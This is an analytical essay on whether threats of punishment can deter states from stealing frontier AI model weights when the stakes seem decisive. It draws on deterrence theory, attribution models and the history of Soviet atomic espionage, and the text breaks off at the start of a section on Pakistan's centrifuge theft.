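# Whether deterrence against AI theft collapses when the strategic stakes become decisive

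## How the threat of punishment deters theft, and why high stakes might defeat it

Deterrence means discouraging an act by convincing whoever is considering it that the consequences would outweigh the benefits. States rely on it against invasion and nuclear attack. They also try to use it against the theft of technology, usually by threatening criminal charges, economic sanctions, export bans and public disgrace. These threats have become more important with artificial intelligence, because some researchers and officials expect that a frontier model (an AI model among the most capable of its time) could one day settle a contest between great powers. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers learned in training, so a thief who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model.

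Stakes become decisive when a state believes that having or lacking a technology will determine its power or survival against a rival. The threat of an indictment may do little to deter a government that believes this about a foreign company's AI model.

### Punishment and denial

*Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019), a study for the American government laboratory Sandia, defines deterrence as creating conditions in which an adversary holds back because it believes it would lose more than it gained by acting. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025) divides deterrence into the usual two main types, punishment and denial.

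Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening to punish whoever commits it. According to Uribe and colleagues, this works only if the deterrer communicates the threat and can carry it out, and the adversary believes the threat and judges that the punishment would outweigh the gain. A threat's credibility is the degree to which its target expects the deterrer to carry it out. Punishment also requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out a theft or attack well enough to act on it. Tracing a computer is not enough, because an investigator may know the machine, its owner and its location and still not know who gave the order, or be unable to prove it to others.

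Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to succeed or be worthwhile. Better locks, staff vetting and isolated networks work even if the defender never identifies the thief. According to a table by the political scientist Joseph Nye, reproduced by Uribe and colleagues, denial works against small states and criminals but only imperfectly against advanced states. Advanced states are also the most likely to steal a strategic technology. Nye counts economic interdependence and reputation as further restraints, which are stronger on a major trading power such as China than on North Korea. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, he adds that the punishment for a cyberattack need not be another cyberattack.

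A state relies on people to steal for it, such as intelligence officers, hired hackers, and engineers inside the target company. Each of them weighs personal risks and rewards that differ from the government's. An engineer who lives in California risks prison there, but a military hacker who never leaves his own country mostly does not. The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, judged that long prison sentences might deter some hackers but probably not the most serious ones, many of whom live beyond the reach of American law enforcement.

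When one agent is convicted, the government behind the operation loses only a source and suffers some embarrassment. But if the prospect of prison frightens off enough recruits, theft becomes harder and more expensive for the state, so punishing individuals also works as a form of denial against the state. This effect has limits, because a state can offer more pay and some people do not steal for money. Several of the atomic spies who gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union acted on their political beliefs.

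### The thief's condition

A simple inequality brings these pieces together. A state that weighs only expected gains and losses will steal if

**sV > K + a·r·C**

Here V is the value of the prize to the thief, s is the chance that the operation succeeds, and K is the cost of mounting it. The chance that the victim identifies the thief is a, the chance that the victim then punishes the thief is r, and the loss that punishment inflicts on the thief is C. Denial works by lowering s or raising K, while punishment works through a, r and C.

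The Wikipedia article *Deterrence theory* states nearly the same general rule, that a threat deters when the harm it threatens, multiplied by the chance that it is carried out, exceeds the benefit of the act multiplied by the chance of success. For theft, it helps to split the chance of punishment into the chance that the victim finds the thief and the chance that the victim then punishes the thief.

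Suppose a state is considering stealing a design worth $1 billion to it. The operation would cost $50 million and have a 30% chance of success, so the expected gain is $300 million. The victim has a 60% chance of identifying the thief and, if it does, a 50% chance of imposing a punishment that costs the thief $1 billion. The expected punishment is therefore also $300 million (0.6 × 0.5 × $1 billion), and the operation brings the total expected cost to $350 million. On average the thief would lose money, but only $50 million, and it would break even if the design were worth about $1.17 billion.

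Now let the prize be worth $100 billion and leave everything else alone.

| Situation | Expected gain (sV) | Expected cost (K + a·r·C) | Does theft pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = $1 billion | $300 million | $350 million | No |
| V = $100 billion | $30 billion | $350 million | Yes |
| V = $100 billion, identification and punishment certain | $30 billion | $1.05 billion | Yes |
| V = $100 billion, C = $100 billion | $30 billion | $30.05 billion | No |
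| V = $100 billion, s = 0.3% | $300 million | $350 million | No |

To deter theft of the larger prize, the victim must raise the punishment about a hundredfold or cut the thief's chance of success from 30% to about 0.3%. Always finding and punishing the thief would not help much, because a $1 billion penalty would still protect only prizes worth less than $3.5 billion.

The expected punishment for theft should include only the penalties a state would avoid by not stealing. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped Cold War deterrence theory, wrote in a passage reprinted in *Beyond Punishment* that violence can coerce only if it is anticipated and "avoidable by accommodation". A state that expects sanctions whether or not it steals has little to lose by stealing.

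### The argument that deterrence collapses

In ordinary industrial espionage, V is limited by the profits of the industry concerned, but it has no obvious limit when the stolen technology could bring dominance over rivals. Forecasts of such dominance raise V further. In 2024, for example, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that whoever first builds superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.

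Fear also raises V. Because the state compares stealing with not stealing, V includes the losses it would avoid as well as the gains it would make. A government with modest ambitions may still dread a rival that alone holds the technology, and that dread counts fully toward V. Defense Priorities, drawing on the international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz, holds that the states that survive learn to value security above their other goals. If that is right, a fine or an asset freeze will hardly deter a government that believes its survival is at stake.

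Legal penalties are limited. A court can imprison only the people it catches, a finance ministry can freeze only the assets within its reach, and an export ban affects only goods the thief still buys from the victim. In April 2026 a US House committee approved a bill against the copying of American AI models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill's penalties are a public list of offenders and sanctions against them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that export controls and sanctions may do little to deter state-sanctioned copying if they become a cost of doing business.

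The victim could threaten a much larger punishment, even war. But a punishment that costs the thief $100 billion will usually hurt the punisher too, so r tends to fall as C rises. A successful theft may lower r further, because a decisive technology would make the thief more dangerous to punish. The belief that the technology is decisive therefore makes theft more attractive and the threat of punishment less credible, which is the hardest part of the argument to answer.

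The argument that high stakes defeat deterrence has two limits. First, V measures the value of the theft, which can be far smaller than the value of the technology. A state that could build the same technology itself in two years gains only those two years by stealing it, and gains less if it lacks the chips or engineers to use it. The two values are close only if a short lead would be decisive. Second, the argument does not cover threats to the thief's survival or to its own AI project. Nuclear deterrence relies on threats to survival, and one proposal for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Denial could also still deter theft, though any security department would find it very hard to hold the thief's success rate to 0.3%.

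### Lindsay's reply: the victim's effort also grows

The argument that deterrence collapses at high stakes holds the victim's behavior fixed as the target becomes more valuable. In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studies cybersecurity, built a formal model in which the victim responds. He wanted to explain why anonymous attacks are so common against low-value targets but so rare against high-value ones. If anonymity defeated deterrence everywhere, we would expect attackers to go after the most valuable targets too.

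Lindsay argued that a valuable target tends to be complicated and well guarded, so attacking it takes more preparation and gives the attacker more chances to make a revealing mistake. A defender who might ignore a minor intrusion will also devote far more resources to finding the culprit of a serious one, and will accept more risk in retaliating. Lindsay concluded that deterrence fails against the mass of small intrusions but works much better against attacks on the most valuable targets, so the many visible failures are weak evidence about how well it works in the cases that matter most.

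Uribe and colleagues reach a similar view with a different argument. Fewer actors are capable of more severe attacks, so there are fewer suspects and attribution becomes easier. They present this as a general tendency and say that nobody knows the precise shape of the relationship.

In terms of the thief's condition, Lindsay's point is that K, a, r and C all rise with V, so a larger prize no longer guarantees a profitable theft. But a and r are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. In the worked example, better attribution and firmer will can raise the expected punishment from $300 million to at most $1 billion. Deterring the theft of a $100 billion prize would also require a costlier operation, a lower chance of success or a far heavier punishment. Lindsay's reply therefore answers the collapse argument only where victims are prepared to go well beyond courts and sanctions, or where they guard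 the prize much better as its value rises.

His assumptions also fit some kinds of attack better than others. The assumption that there are few suspects probably holds for the theft of a frontier model, since few states could both steal one and run it at scale. The assumption that the victim detects the attack fits theft badly, because copying a model leaves the original in place, and a victim who hasn't noticed a theft won't investigate it. Uribe and colleagues point out that a victim may not learn of a cyberattack for weeks or months. Even when a cyberattack causes physical damage, the victim may not recognize it as an attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that made Iranian centrifuges malfunction for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic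 sabotage.

This affects Lindsay's evidence as well as his assumptions. The scarcity of known attacks on high-value targets is decent evidence that destructive attacks on them are rare, but weaker evidence that copying is rare, because the most successful thefts would not be among the known cases.

A file also does not become harder to copy because it is worth more. An attacker who wants to black out a power grid has to learn how that grid works, but one who wants model weights needs access and a way to get the data out, and only the owner's precautions make that difficult. The owner is usually a company, which stands to lose revenue, while its country may lose a strategic lead. The company therefore has reason to spend less on protection than the country would want. In Lindsay's model, the defender's effort grows with the stakes, but that is less likely when the asset's owner would not suffer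 most of the loss.

The victim may also lack the will to retaliate, because punishing a thief cannot take the copy back. If more thefts are likely to follow, the victim has a reason to punish this one, since doing so may prevent the next. Much of that reason disappears if a single theft would decide the contest, and the thief can foresee this. The victim might still punish the thief to warn other states.

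Lindsay himself has cautioned against expecting too much from attribution. Commenting on a later game-theoretic study of cyber conflict in Science News' *Choosing the right cyberattack response is a complicated game*, he said, "It's not just about whodunit." According to the study, whether a response makes sense depends on how much the two sides know about each other.

### When better attribution weakens deterrence

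Baliga and colleagues showed that better attribution does not always help the defender, although the thief's condition suggests it should, since a higher a means a higher expected punishment. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to strike. The defender then receives an ambiguous signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. It can miss an attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. The defender benefits from punishing the guilty but is harmed by punishing the innocent, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of a party's guilt.

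An attacker in this model compares its gain, measured as a multiple of the penalty, with how much attacking raises its chance of punishment. In the notation used above, and leaving false alarms aside, it attacks if (sV − K)/C is greater than a·r. Because a·r can never exceed 1, an attacker whose gain is larger than the penalty will attack however good attribution is. The ratio is about 30 for the $100 billion prize with a $1 billion penalty. The model's findings about attribution therefore apply only to thieves whom the available penalty could deter, at least in principle.

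Attribution has odd effects among such thieves. In one of the paper's examples, the United States faces a single possible attacker, North Korea. An alarm pointing to North Korean servers goes off after three quarters of real attacks, but also a quarter of the time when there was no attack. The United States is willing to retaliate if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks with probability 1/4, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of the alarms.

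American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they manage to find it in a quarter of all attacks. Finding it proves North Korea's guilt, and the United States retaliates. But an alarm without the snippet is now weaker evidence against North Korea than it was before. The United States now retaliates after only a third of those alarms, and the probability of an attack rises from 1/4 to 1/3, even though the United States has strictly better information.

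In another example, Iran faces two possible attackers, Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but it never mistakes one for a Saudi attack. Israel attacks in 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in half of its own. Iran then improves its detection so that it misses no Israeli attacks, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran needs to be more than 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates, and it can no longer reach that level when the evidence points to Saudi Arabia. The Saudis, now safe, attack at every opportunity. Their attacks also make the evidence that used to point to Israel less reliable, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

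This second result comes from an effect that appears throughout the model. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it, and the others can attack more safely. If one state came to see AI theft as a matter of survival, its thefts might make it safer for states with much weaker motives to steal too.

Baliga and colleagues proved that deterrence improves when the defender reduces false alarms, or when it detects more attacks and identifies the newly detected attackers correctly. Other improvements can weaken deterrence, but this depends on the attackers having some idea of what the defender can see, so a secret improvement can only benefit the defender.

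The model's results on retaliation bear more directly on legal penalties. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive means of retaliation always strengthens deterrence. Giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because an uncertain defender will be tempted to use the mild option where it would otherwise have used the harsh one. A new sanctions list could have this effect if the defender used it in place of a harsher penalty. The defender also does better if it can commit in advance to retaliating, and it should concentrate on the attackers that are easiest to deter, who need not be the most aggressive. A thief that believes its survival is at stake would be hard to deter, so a limited threat would be better directed at others.

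All of this assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it were certain who was guilty. Baliga and colleagues make that assumption to isolate the problem of attribution. When the stakes are decisive, this is the assumption most in doubt, so their model cannot settle whether deterrence would then collapse.

### What to ask of each case

No archive records a value for s or r, but historians and investigators can often establish what the numbers stand for. For any theft, they first need to find out what the victim threatened, if anything, and whether the threat applied to the state behind the theft or only to the people it used. They then need to know whether the thief believed the threat, since deterrence depends on the thief's estimate of the danger, not the actual danger. Finally, they need to know whether the victim carried out the threat, because that shapes what the next thief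 will believe.

The last question is what changed the thief's conduct, and it is the easiest to get wrong. States can stop stealing because security has improved or because they already have what they wanted, so a fall in theft does not prove that a threat worked.

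## Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian participation. Soviet agents reported on it throughout, and on August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States had first exploded in 1945. Few stolen technologies have come closer to being decisive, and the Soviet government had much to lose if the United States, its wartime ally, discovered the theft.

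Historians have both American and Soviet records of the case. American codebreakers in the Venona project decrypted some of the cables between Moscow and its intelligence officers abroad, and *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) reports that the American government had released about 2,900 of these messages by 1996. *Yellow Notebook No.1* (Vassiliev, 2007) contains Alexander Vassiliev's copies and summaries of KGB files on the atomic spies, which he read between 1993 and 1996. (Historians generally use the name KGB even for the 1940s, when the agency had other names.) Vassiliev chose what to write down, and the officers who wrote the files wanted their work to look useful, but they also complained constantly about failure and delay, which they had little reason to invent.

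### What Moscow learned, 1941–1944

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, began spying for Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, in August 1941 while working on the British bomb project. The GRU forwarded his first calculations that September. Before the end of the year the KGB also had secret British documents from John Cairncross, a British official and one of the Cambridge spies. In an August 1945 report, the KGB called Cairncross's documents the starting point for Soviet atomic work, but it was judging its own contribution, and the GRU already had material from Fuchs.

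Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, distrusted the early reports and, according to Andrew Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, thought the British and Americans were probably trying to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. But by April 1942, KGB headquarters was sending New York detailed questions about how the Americans separated uranium, how they meant to detonate a bomb, and how far the Germans had got. In November it told its London officers that the leadership was about to make "a decision of national importance" on uranium and needed more intelligence. In 1943 the Soviet government set up a special laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

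Much of the best Soviet information about the American project came from Britain, because the Americans sent reports there under an exchange agreement. In 1944 a scientist in Cambridge, code-named Eric, borrowed a colleague's key to a library of secret reports. The KGB copied the key and obtained every American report in the latest batch. The KGB's New York station did much worse. In November 1944 KGB planners complained that it had recruited only one atomic source by its own efforts, and that he had little access and did not know whom he was helping.

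### How the implosion design reached Kurchatov

Fuchs moved to the United States with a group of British scientists in late 1943, and the GRU handed him over to the KGB. In February 1944 he met his courier, the American chemist Harry Gold, in New York. At first he passed Gold papers on separating uranium by diffusion. That August he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs.

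A fission bomb has to bring together a critical mass, which is enough fissile material to sustain a chain reaction, before the heat blows the material apart. The simplest design fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. This does not work with plutonium, so the Los Alamos scientists surrounded a plutonium core with explosives that compressed it, a method called implosion. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the core's density cuts the critical mass to a quarter.

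The implosion design was especially useful to the Soviet Union because it used plutonium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a history of the atomic spies written for AI policy researchers, explains that the Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviets was good enough for making plutonium, but separating uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen design therefore helped the Soviets get around the Allies' attempt to deny them good ore.

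Moscow received the bomb design from more than one person. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old Los Alamos physicist, volunteered in October 1944 while on leave in New York. He asked at a Soviet film company how to reach someone official, and the director sent him to Sergey Kurnakov, a military journalist. Kurnakov suspected a trap but accepted Hall's written report, partly because he alone would be in danger if he was right. That winter, Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, through Greenglass's wife, Ruth.

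In June 1945 Gold traveled to New Mexico and collected material from both Fuchs and Greenglass. Fuchs gave him the design of the bomb and said it would be tested around July 10, six days before the actual test. Greenglass's material from that summer included a hand-drawn sketch and notes on the implosion bomb, according to the history writer Sarah Pruitt. In September Fuchs reported how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium. By October Beria had a detailed plan of the bomb for Soviet scientists to duplicate, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

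George Koval, who worked for the GRU at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, made a smaller contribution. He reported on the production of polonium, a rare element used in the device that started the chain reaction, and on its shipment to Los Alamos. In Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, the historian David Holloway says that Fuchs passed detailed information on the bomb's design, while Koval knew that polonium played some part in it. Historians identified a fourth spy at wartime Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Story of Oscar Seborer*.

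The stolen information was more valuable because it came from two independent sources, which made a hoax much less likely. Kurchatov's scientists had to consider that the FBI might have planted a false design, and their leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. The Soviets still took nearly four years to test the design after receiving it, because they had to make the plutonium. Their first experimental reactor started in December 1946 and their first production reactor in 1948.

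### How much the bomb mattered to Stalin before Hiroshima

The collapse argument fits this case only if Soviet leaders saw the stakes as decisive. Their intelligence officers took the bomb seriously well before Hiroshima, but the government was much slower to do so. In August 1943 the KGB made the bomb the main priority for its technical intelligence officers in Britain and the United States. That same month Pavel Fitin, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, complained that the new Soviet laboratory was taking far too long to get started. In a plan drawn up after Germany's defeat, KGB officers wrote that the laboratory held up to 3,000 pages of material they had stolen and had barely used it. They wanted Beria to get it organized and translated.

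The Soviet Union was fighting Germany on its own soil and had few scientists or factories to spare for a weapon that might arrive after the war, so it might have neglected the stolen papers even if it believed the bomb would be decisive. But a government that expected the bomb to decide its survival would probably have had the papers translated. The spying did not depend on that belief either, since the Soviet Union was stealing many kinds of Allied technology. As late as March 1945, the New York station was reporting that it had less good material on the bomb than on aircraft or radar.

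President Truman mentioned the new weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. According to an account that reached the KGB, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, later told acquaintances that Stalin's expression had not changed and that Truman had taken this as indifference. Stalin may have been indifferent, or he may have been hiding what his spies had told him.

After Hiroshima, in August 1945, Fitin wrote that the bomb now belonged at the forefront of intelligence work, though his service had learned the details of the explosion from an American press conference. Stalin put Beria in charge of a crash program to build a Soviet bomb, which drew in hundreds of institutes and factories. According to Michael Gordin, a historian of the early nuclear arms race, Stalin still did not think nuclear weapons mattered very much in themselves, but he understood how much they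 mattered to the Americans. Even if the bomb would not decide a war, an American monopoly could give Washington the upper hand in every dispute.

The most important thefts therefore happened before the Soviet leadership treated the bomb as decisive. Moscow was willing to spy on an ally even when it thought less was at stake, so the case is weak evidence that decisive stakes overcame its caution.

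### What the Soviet state risked

During the war the Soviet Union depended on American trucks, food, metals and machinery supplied under Lend-Lease, an aid program that sent it about $11 billion in goods. It also needed its allies to fight Germany in the west. A serious quarrel over espionage could have endangered both, and some sympathizers assumed that Moscow would not take the risk. In October 1945 an American physicist, code-named Method, told a contact that the Soviet government would forbid any attempt to get the bomb's secrets if it knew of one, because of the damage to relations with the United States. He was wrong, since the contact was already a KGB source.

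American leaders knew during the war that the Soviets were spying on the project. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote in his diary on December 31, 1944 that he had told President Roosevelt about the spying. Washington responded by guarding the secret more closely. Greenglass reported that the managers of Los Alamos were openly trying to keep information from the Russians. There is no known American warning to Moscow that spying on the bomb would cost it aid or the alliance.

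Soviet leaders would have had good reason to doubt such a warning. In 1944 the United States needed the Soviet army to keep fighting Germany and wanted it to join the war against Japan, so cutting off supplies would have hurt the United States too. The project's leaders also had worries besides espionage. The historian Alex Wellerstein found that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was particularly anxious to hide its enormous budget from Congress. After the war Groves said that his security system was meant mainly to prevent leaks and indiscretions rather than to find disloyal staff.

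By late 1945 the United States had less aid and cooperation to withhold from the Soviet Union. It had ended Lend-Lease with the defeat of Japan, for reasons unrelated to espionage, and the alliance was breaking down anyway. In 1946 the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had given atomic secrets to the Soviets. A British court sent him to prison, but no government imposed a comparable penalty on the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites research suggesting that the affair may have made the United States less willing to place nuclear weapons under international control. If so, the spying did harm Soviet interests, but nobody had threatened that consequence beforehand.

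The gravest danger to the Soviet Union was a preventive attack by the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons. Early in 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the ability of any power outside its alliances to build atomic bombs. Other officers and some public figures made similar arguments, but Truman never adopted preventive war as policy. NSC-68, a secret strategy review by his advisers, considered and rejected it in April 1950. That August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace, and the administration disowned the speech. In September the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week.

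These proposals concerned the Soviet bomb and Soviet power in general, not espionage. Two of the best-known calls for attack came after the Soviet test, when the United States could no longer prevent a Soviet bomb. During their monopoly the Americans had few atomic weapons, about a dozen in 1947 and about fifty in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. The Americans also thought they had time. In July 1948 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

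The Soviet leadership may well have feared an attack and certainly accepted some risk of one. But it never had to weigh a specific American threat against the value of the stolen secrets. The case shows what risks a state would run for the bomb, but not whether a clear threat would have stopped it.

### The suspension of 1945

On September 5, 1945, Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that exposed a spy ring in Canada. Three days later KGB headquarters ordered New York and London to suspend contact with important atomic sources for two or three months. The order, as Vassiliev summarized it, cited reports that Western counterintelligence was tightening the protection of atomic research. It did not mention Gouzenko, so the timing may be a coincidence.

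The New York station objected because Gold was due to see Fuchs, who might soon leave for England, and the station wanted to arrange a password so that its officers could find him there. Headquarters relented. Gold met Fuchs on September 19 and received material on the Hiroshima bomb, and Greenglass handed over more papers the next day.

In October the FBI detained a KGB source code-named Huron for three days, on the pretext that its agents had mistaken him for an escaped mental patient. Citing this incident and heavier surveillance, headquarters issued a stricter order on October 27, telling New York to suspend contact with Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Rosenberg and Gold. In November Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had carried messages and managed sources for the KGB, told the FBI what she knew. By the end of December the KGB had established that she had exposed Abraham Brothman, an engineer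 who had passed material through Gold. A later KGB report gave Gouzenko's defection as the reason for the order to shut down agent work in the United States.

This suspension lasted far longer than two or three months. Headquarters canceled a meeting with Fuchs planned for December, and by August 1946 it did not know where he was. He had returned to Britain and was trying to contact the KGB through German Communists in London, but headquarters decided to tell him to stop and wait. He did not meet a Soviet officer again until September 1947, two years after his last meeting with Gold. The KGB had resumed work with Rosenberg's group by 1948.

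Exposure thus restrained Soviet spying before any court had punished an atomic spy. Hiroshima had made the bomb more valuable to Moscow than ever, yet within three months Moscow cut contact with its best sources. If a simple version of the collapse argument were right, Moscow would have done the opposite. In terms of the thief's condition, the defections made further meetings less likely to succeed and made the KGB more likely to lose its agents.

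The suspension is weaker evidence than it appears, because the KGB already had the design and could wait. It was also protecting agents it hoped to use again. A suspension in June 1945, before Fuchs delivered the design, would have been stronger evidence. In September, headquarters made exceptions for the meetings it valued most, which suggests that the KGB might not have stopped in June.

The KGB had gone silent to protect its network, but the pause did hurt its operations. Fuchs stayed at Los Alamos until mid-1946 with no one to collect his material. The pause also helped bring Gold, the KGB's most important courier, to the FBI's attention. Gold, who had lost his job and his Soviet support, went to work for Brothman, whom Bentley had exposed, and told Brothman his real name. In May 1947 the FBI questioned Brothman, who named Gold, and agents soon searched Gold's home.

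Publicity also made the spies more cautious after they resumed work. Fuchs visited the United States on official business in November 1947 but declined to meet a Soviet contact there because he expected the Americans to be watching British scientists after the Nunn May affair. In March 1949, citing recent trouble in New York, KGB headquarters told its London officers to stop meeting him outdoors. But in 1948 and early 1949 Fuchs still gave the KGB material on reactors, on bombs the Americans had tested in the Pacific, and on early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

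### Penalties and motives

No spy went to prison for stealing the design until after the Soviet test. *Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 2017) reports that one of the first cables the codebreakers could read, sent in 1944, showed that the Soviets had penetrated the bomb project. By 1948 the decrypts pointed to spies in almost every major American agency of military or diplomatic importance. But the cables used code names, and investigators did not match Fuchs to his until 1949. He confessed in January 1950, after several interviews in which he came to believe that he might keep his job.

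A British court gave Fuchs 14 years, the maximum for his charge. The Soviet news agency TASS said the Soviet government had never heard of him. His confession led the FBI to Gold, who named Greenglass. Greenglass then testified against his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband, Julius. In April 1951 an American court sentenced Greenglass to 15 years and the Rosenbergs to death, and the government executed the couple in June 1953. The KGB files show that Ethel helped recruit her brother's wife, but that her part was much smaller than her husband's.

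| Spy | What he passed | Apparent motive | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Implosion design, production figures, hydrogen bomb ideas | Communism | 14 years, of which he served nine |
| Theodore Hall | Reports on Los Alamos and the implosion design | Communism and fear of an American monopoly | Never charged |
| David Greenglass | Sketches and notes on the implosion bomb | Communism and family ties, with some payment | 15 years |
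| George Koval | Reports on polonium production | Service to the Soviet Union | None; he escaped to the Soviet Union |
| John Cairncross | British documents on the bomb in 1941 | Communism | Never prosecuted |

These penalties bear little relation to the damage. Hall was probably the most important source after Fuchs, and Venona had identified him, but he denied everything when the FBI questioned him. As Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* explains, the government could not use the decrypts in court without revealing that it had broken the Soviet code. Identifying a spy through Venona was therefore not enough to convict him. The government depended on confessions or on catching suspects in the act, so Fuchs, who confessed, went to prison and Hall went free.

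Fuchs is the strongest evidence that heavier or more certain penalties would not have stopped such people. By the time he resumed spying in 1947, he had read about the Nunn May case, including the prosecution's account of how Soviet officers used money to bind their sources. He had refused $1,000 two years earlier, but he told his new contact that he would now take some money to prove his loyalty. When he later confessed, he gave doubts about Soviet policy as his reason.

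Hall also had reasons that the threat of prison could not easily outweigh. He told Kurnakov that the Soviet Union had to keep up with the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference, and that the fate of his generation depended on that country. He still defended his decision more than fifty years later, saying in 1997, according to the Nuclear Museum, that he had considered an American monopoly dangerous.

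But historians hear much more about the people who spied than about those who decided against it. In early 1945 Hall's roommate at Los Alamos, another young physicist, said he would tell the Soviets about the project if he had the chance. When Hall hinted that he had already taken steps, the roommate took it back, and two weeks later he moved out. The story reached Moscow third-hand, and the KGB officer who passed it on concluded that the man shared Hall's beliefs but would not take risks. Method, who thought the Soviet Union should have its own bomb, likewise told Huron that security was too strict to get material out and that any accomplice might be an informer.

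The KGB thought punishment could frighten idealists. In April 1950, after Fuchs's trial, headquarters warned that the persecution of Communists and their sympathizers might lead some of its "less resolute agents" to quit. It told officers to set aside time at every meeting for political conversation. It also tried to reduce the danger to its agents. That May, it sent money and planned a route through Mexico so that Greenglass and his family could escape. His wife had just given birth and was recovering from serious burns, and the FBI was watching their apartment before they could leave.

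*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that severe penalties also changed the kind of person who spied. People who wanted money had little reason to risk decades in prison or execution, so most of those who came forward did so for ideological reasons. One exception was a scientist code-named Quantum, whom the KGB distrusted because he seemed to care only about payment.

Penalties could therefore reduce the number of volunteers, but the Soviet Union needed only a few, because one person could take the secret out. Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees spied for the Soviets. Suppose ten sympathizers had access to the design, and fear of punishment had an independent 80% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one would still go ahead is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Even if fear had a 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance would be about 40%.

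Keeping sympathizers away from the design would have helped more, but the project could not easily do without them, because many of the world's best physicists leaned left and the Americans believed they were racing Germany.

### How much time the spies saved

In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the West, which implies that the spies saved it two or three years. He pointed to its strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, its competent engineers, and the progress its scientists had made on chain reactions before the German invasion. The same strengths allowed Soviet scientists to make good use of the stolen material. Holloway thought espionage would have contributed more if Soviet leaders had paid closer attention to it during the war.

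His estimate is an informed judgment that nobody can check directly, but it fits well with the Soviet Union's September 1951 test of an improved bomb of its own design.

Gordin is more doubtful. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he argued that Soviet scientists spent so much effort checking and adapting the stolen data that it may have saved them no time, though he accepted that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and leans toward Holloway's view.

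The wait for plutonium partly supports Gordin's view. A design delivered in 1945 could not by itself speed up a bomb whose fuel was not ready until 1949, and Soviet physicists might have worked out implosion on their own in the meantime. But the spies also reported on how the Americans made their fissile material, and knowing which methods worked probably prevented serious mistakes. Stalin chose to follow the American path closely because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable.

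American publications also helped the Soviet bomb program. Five days after Hiroshima, the United States released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project. It left out the most sensitive details, but the Soviets used it as a guide to separating isotopes and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. Because the report was public, no threat of punishment could have deterred them from reading it.

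If Holloway is right, the theft gave the Soviet Union the bomb two or three years earlier than it would otherwise have had it, and those years may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed the bomb would keep the Americans out, according to a history by Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev. But by then the Communists had also won the civil war in China, and the United States had withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea. The bomb may have made Stalin bolder, but the United States still intervened when the North invaded.

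## Pakistan's theft of centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, copied centrifuge designs in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bomb. Unlike the Soviet Union, which had never faced a specific threat over its atomic spying, Pakistan faced American laws that set out what a country would lose by building a bomb. The United States imposed these penalties, waived them and imposed them again over more than twenty years.

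### Why Pakistan wanted the bomb

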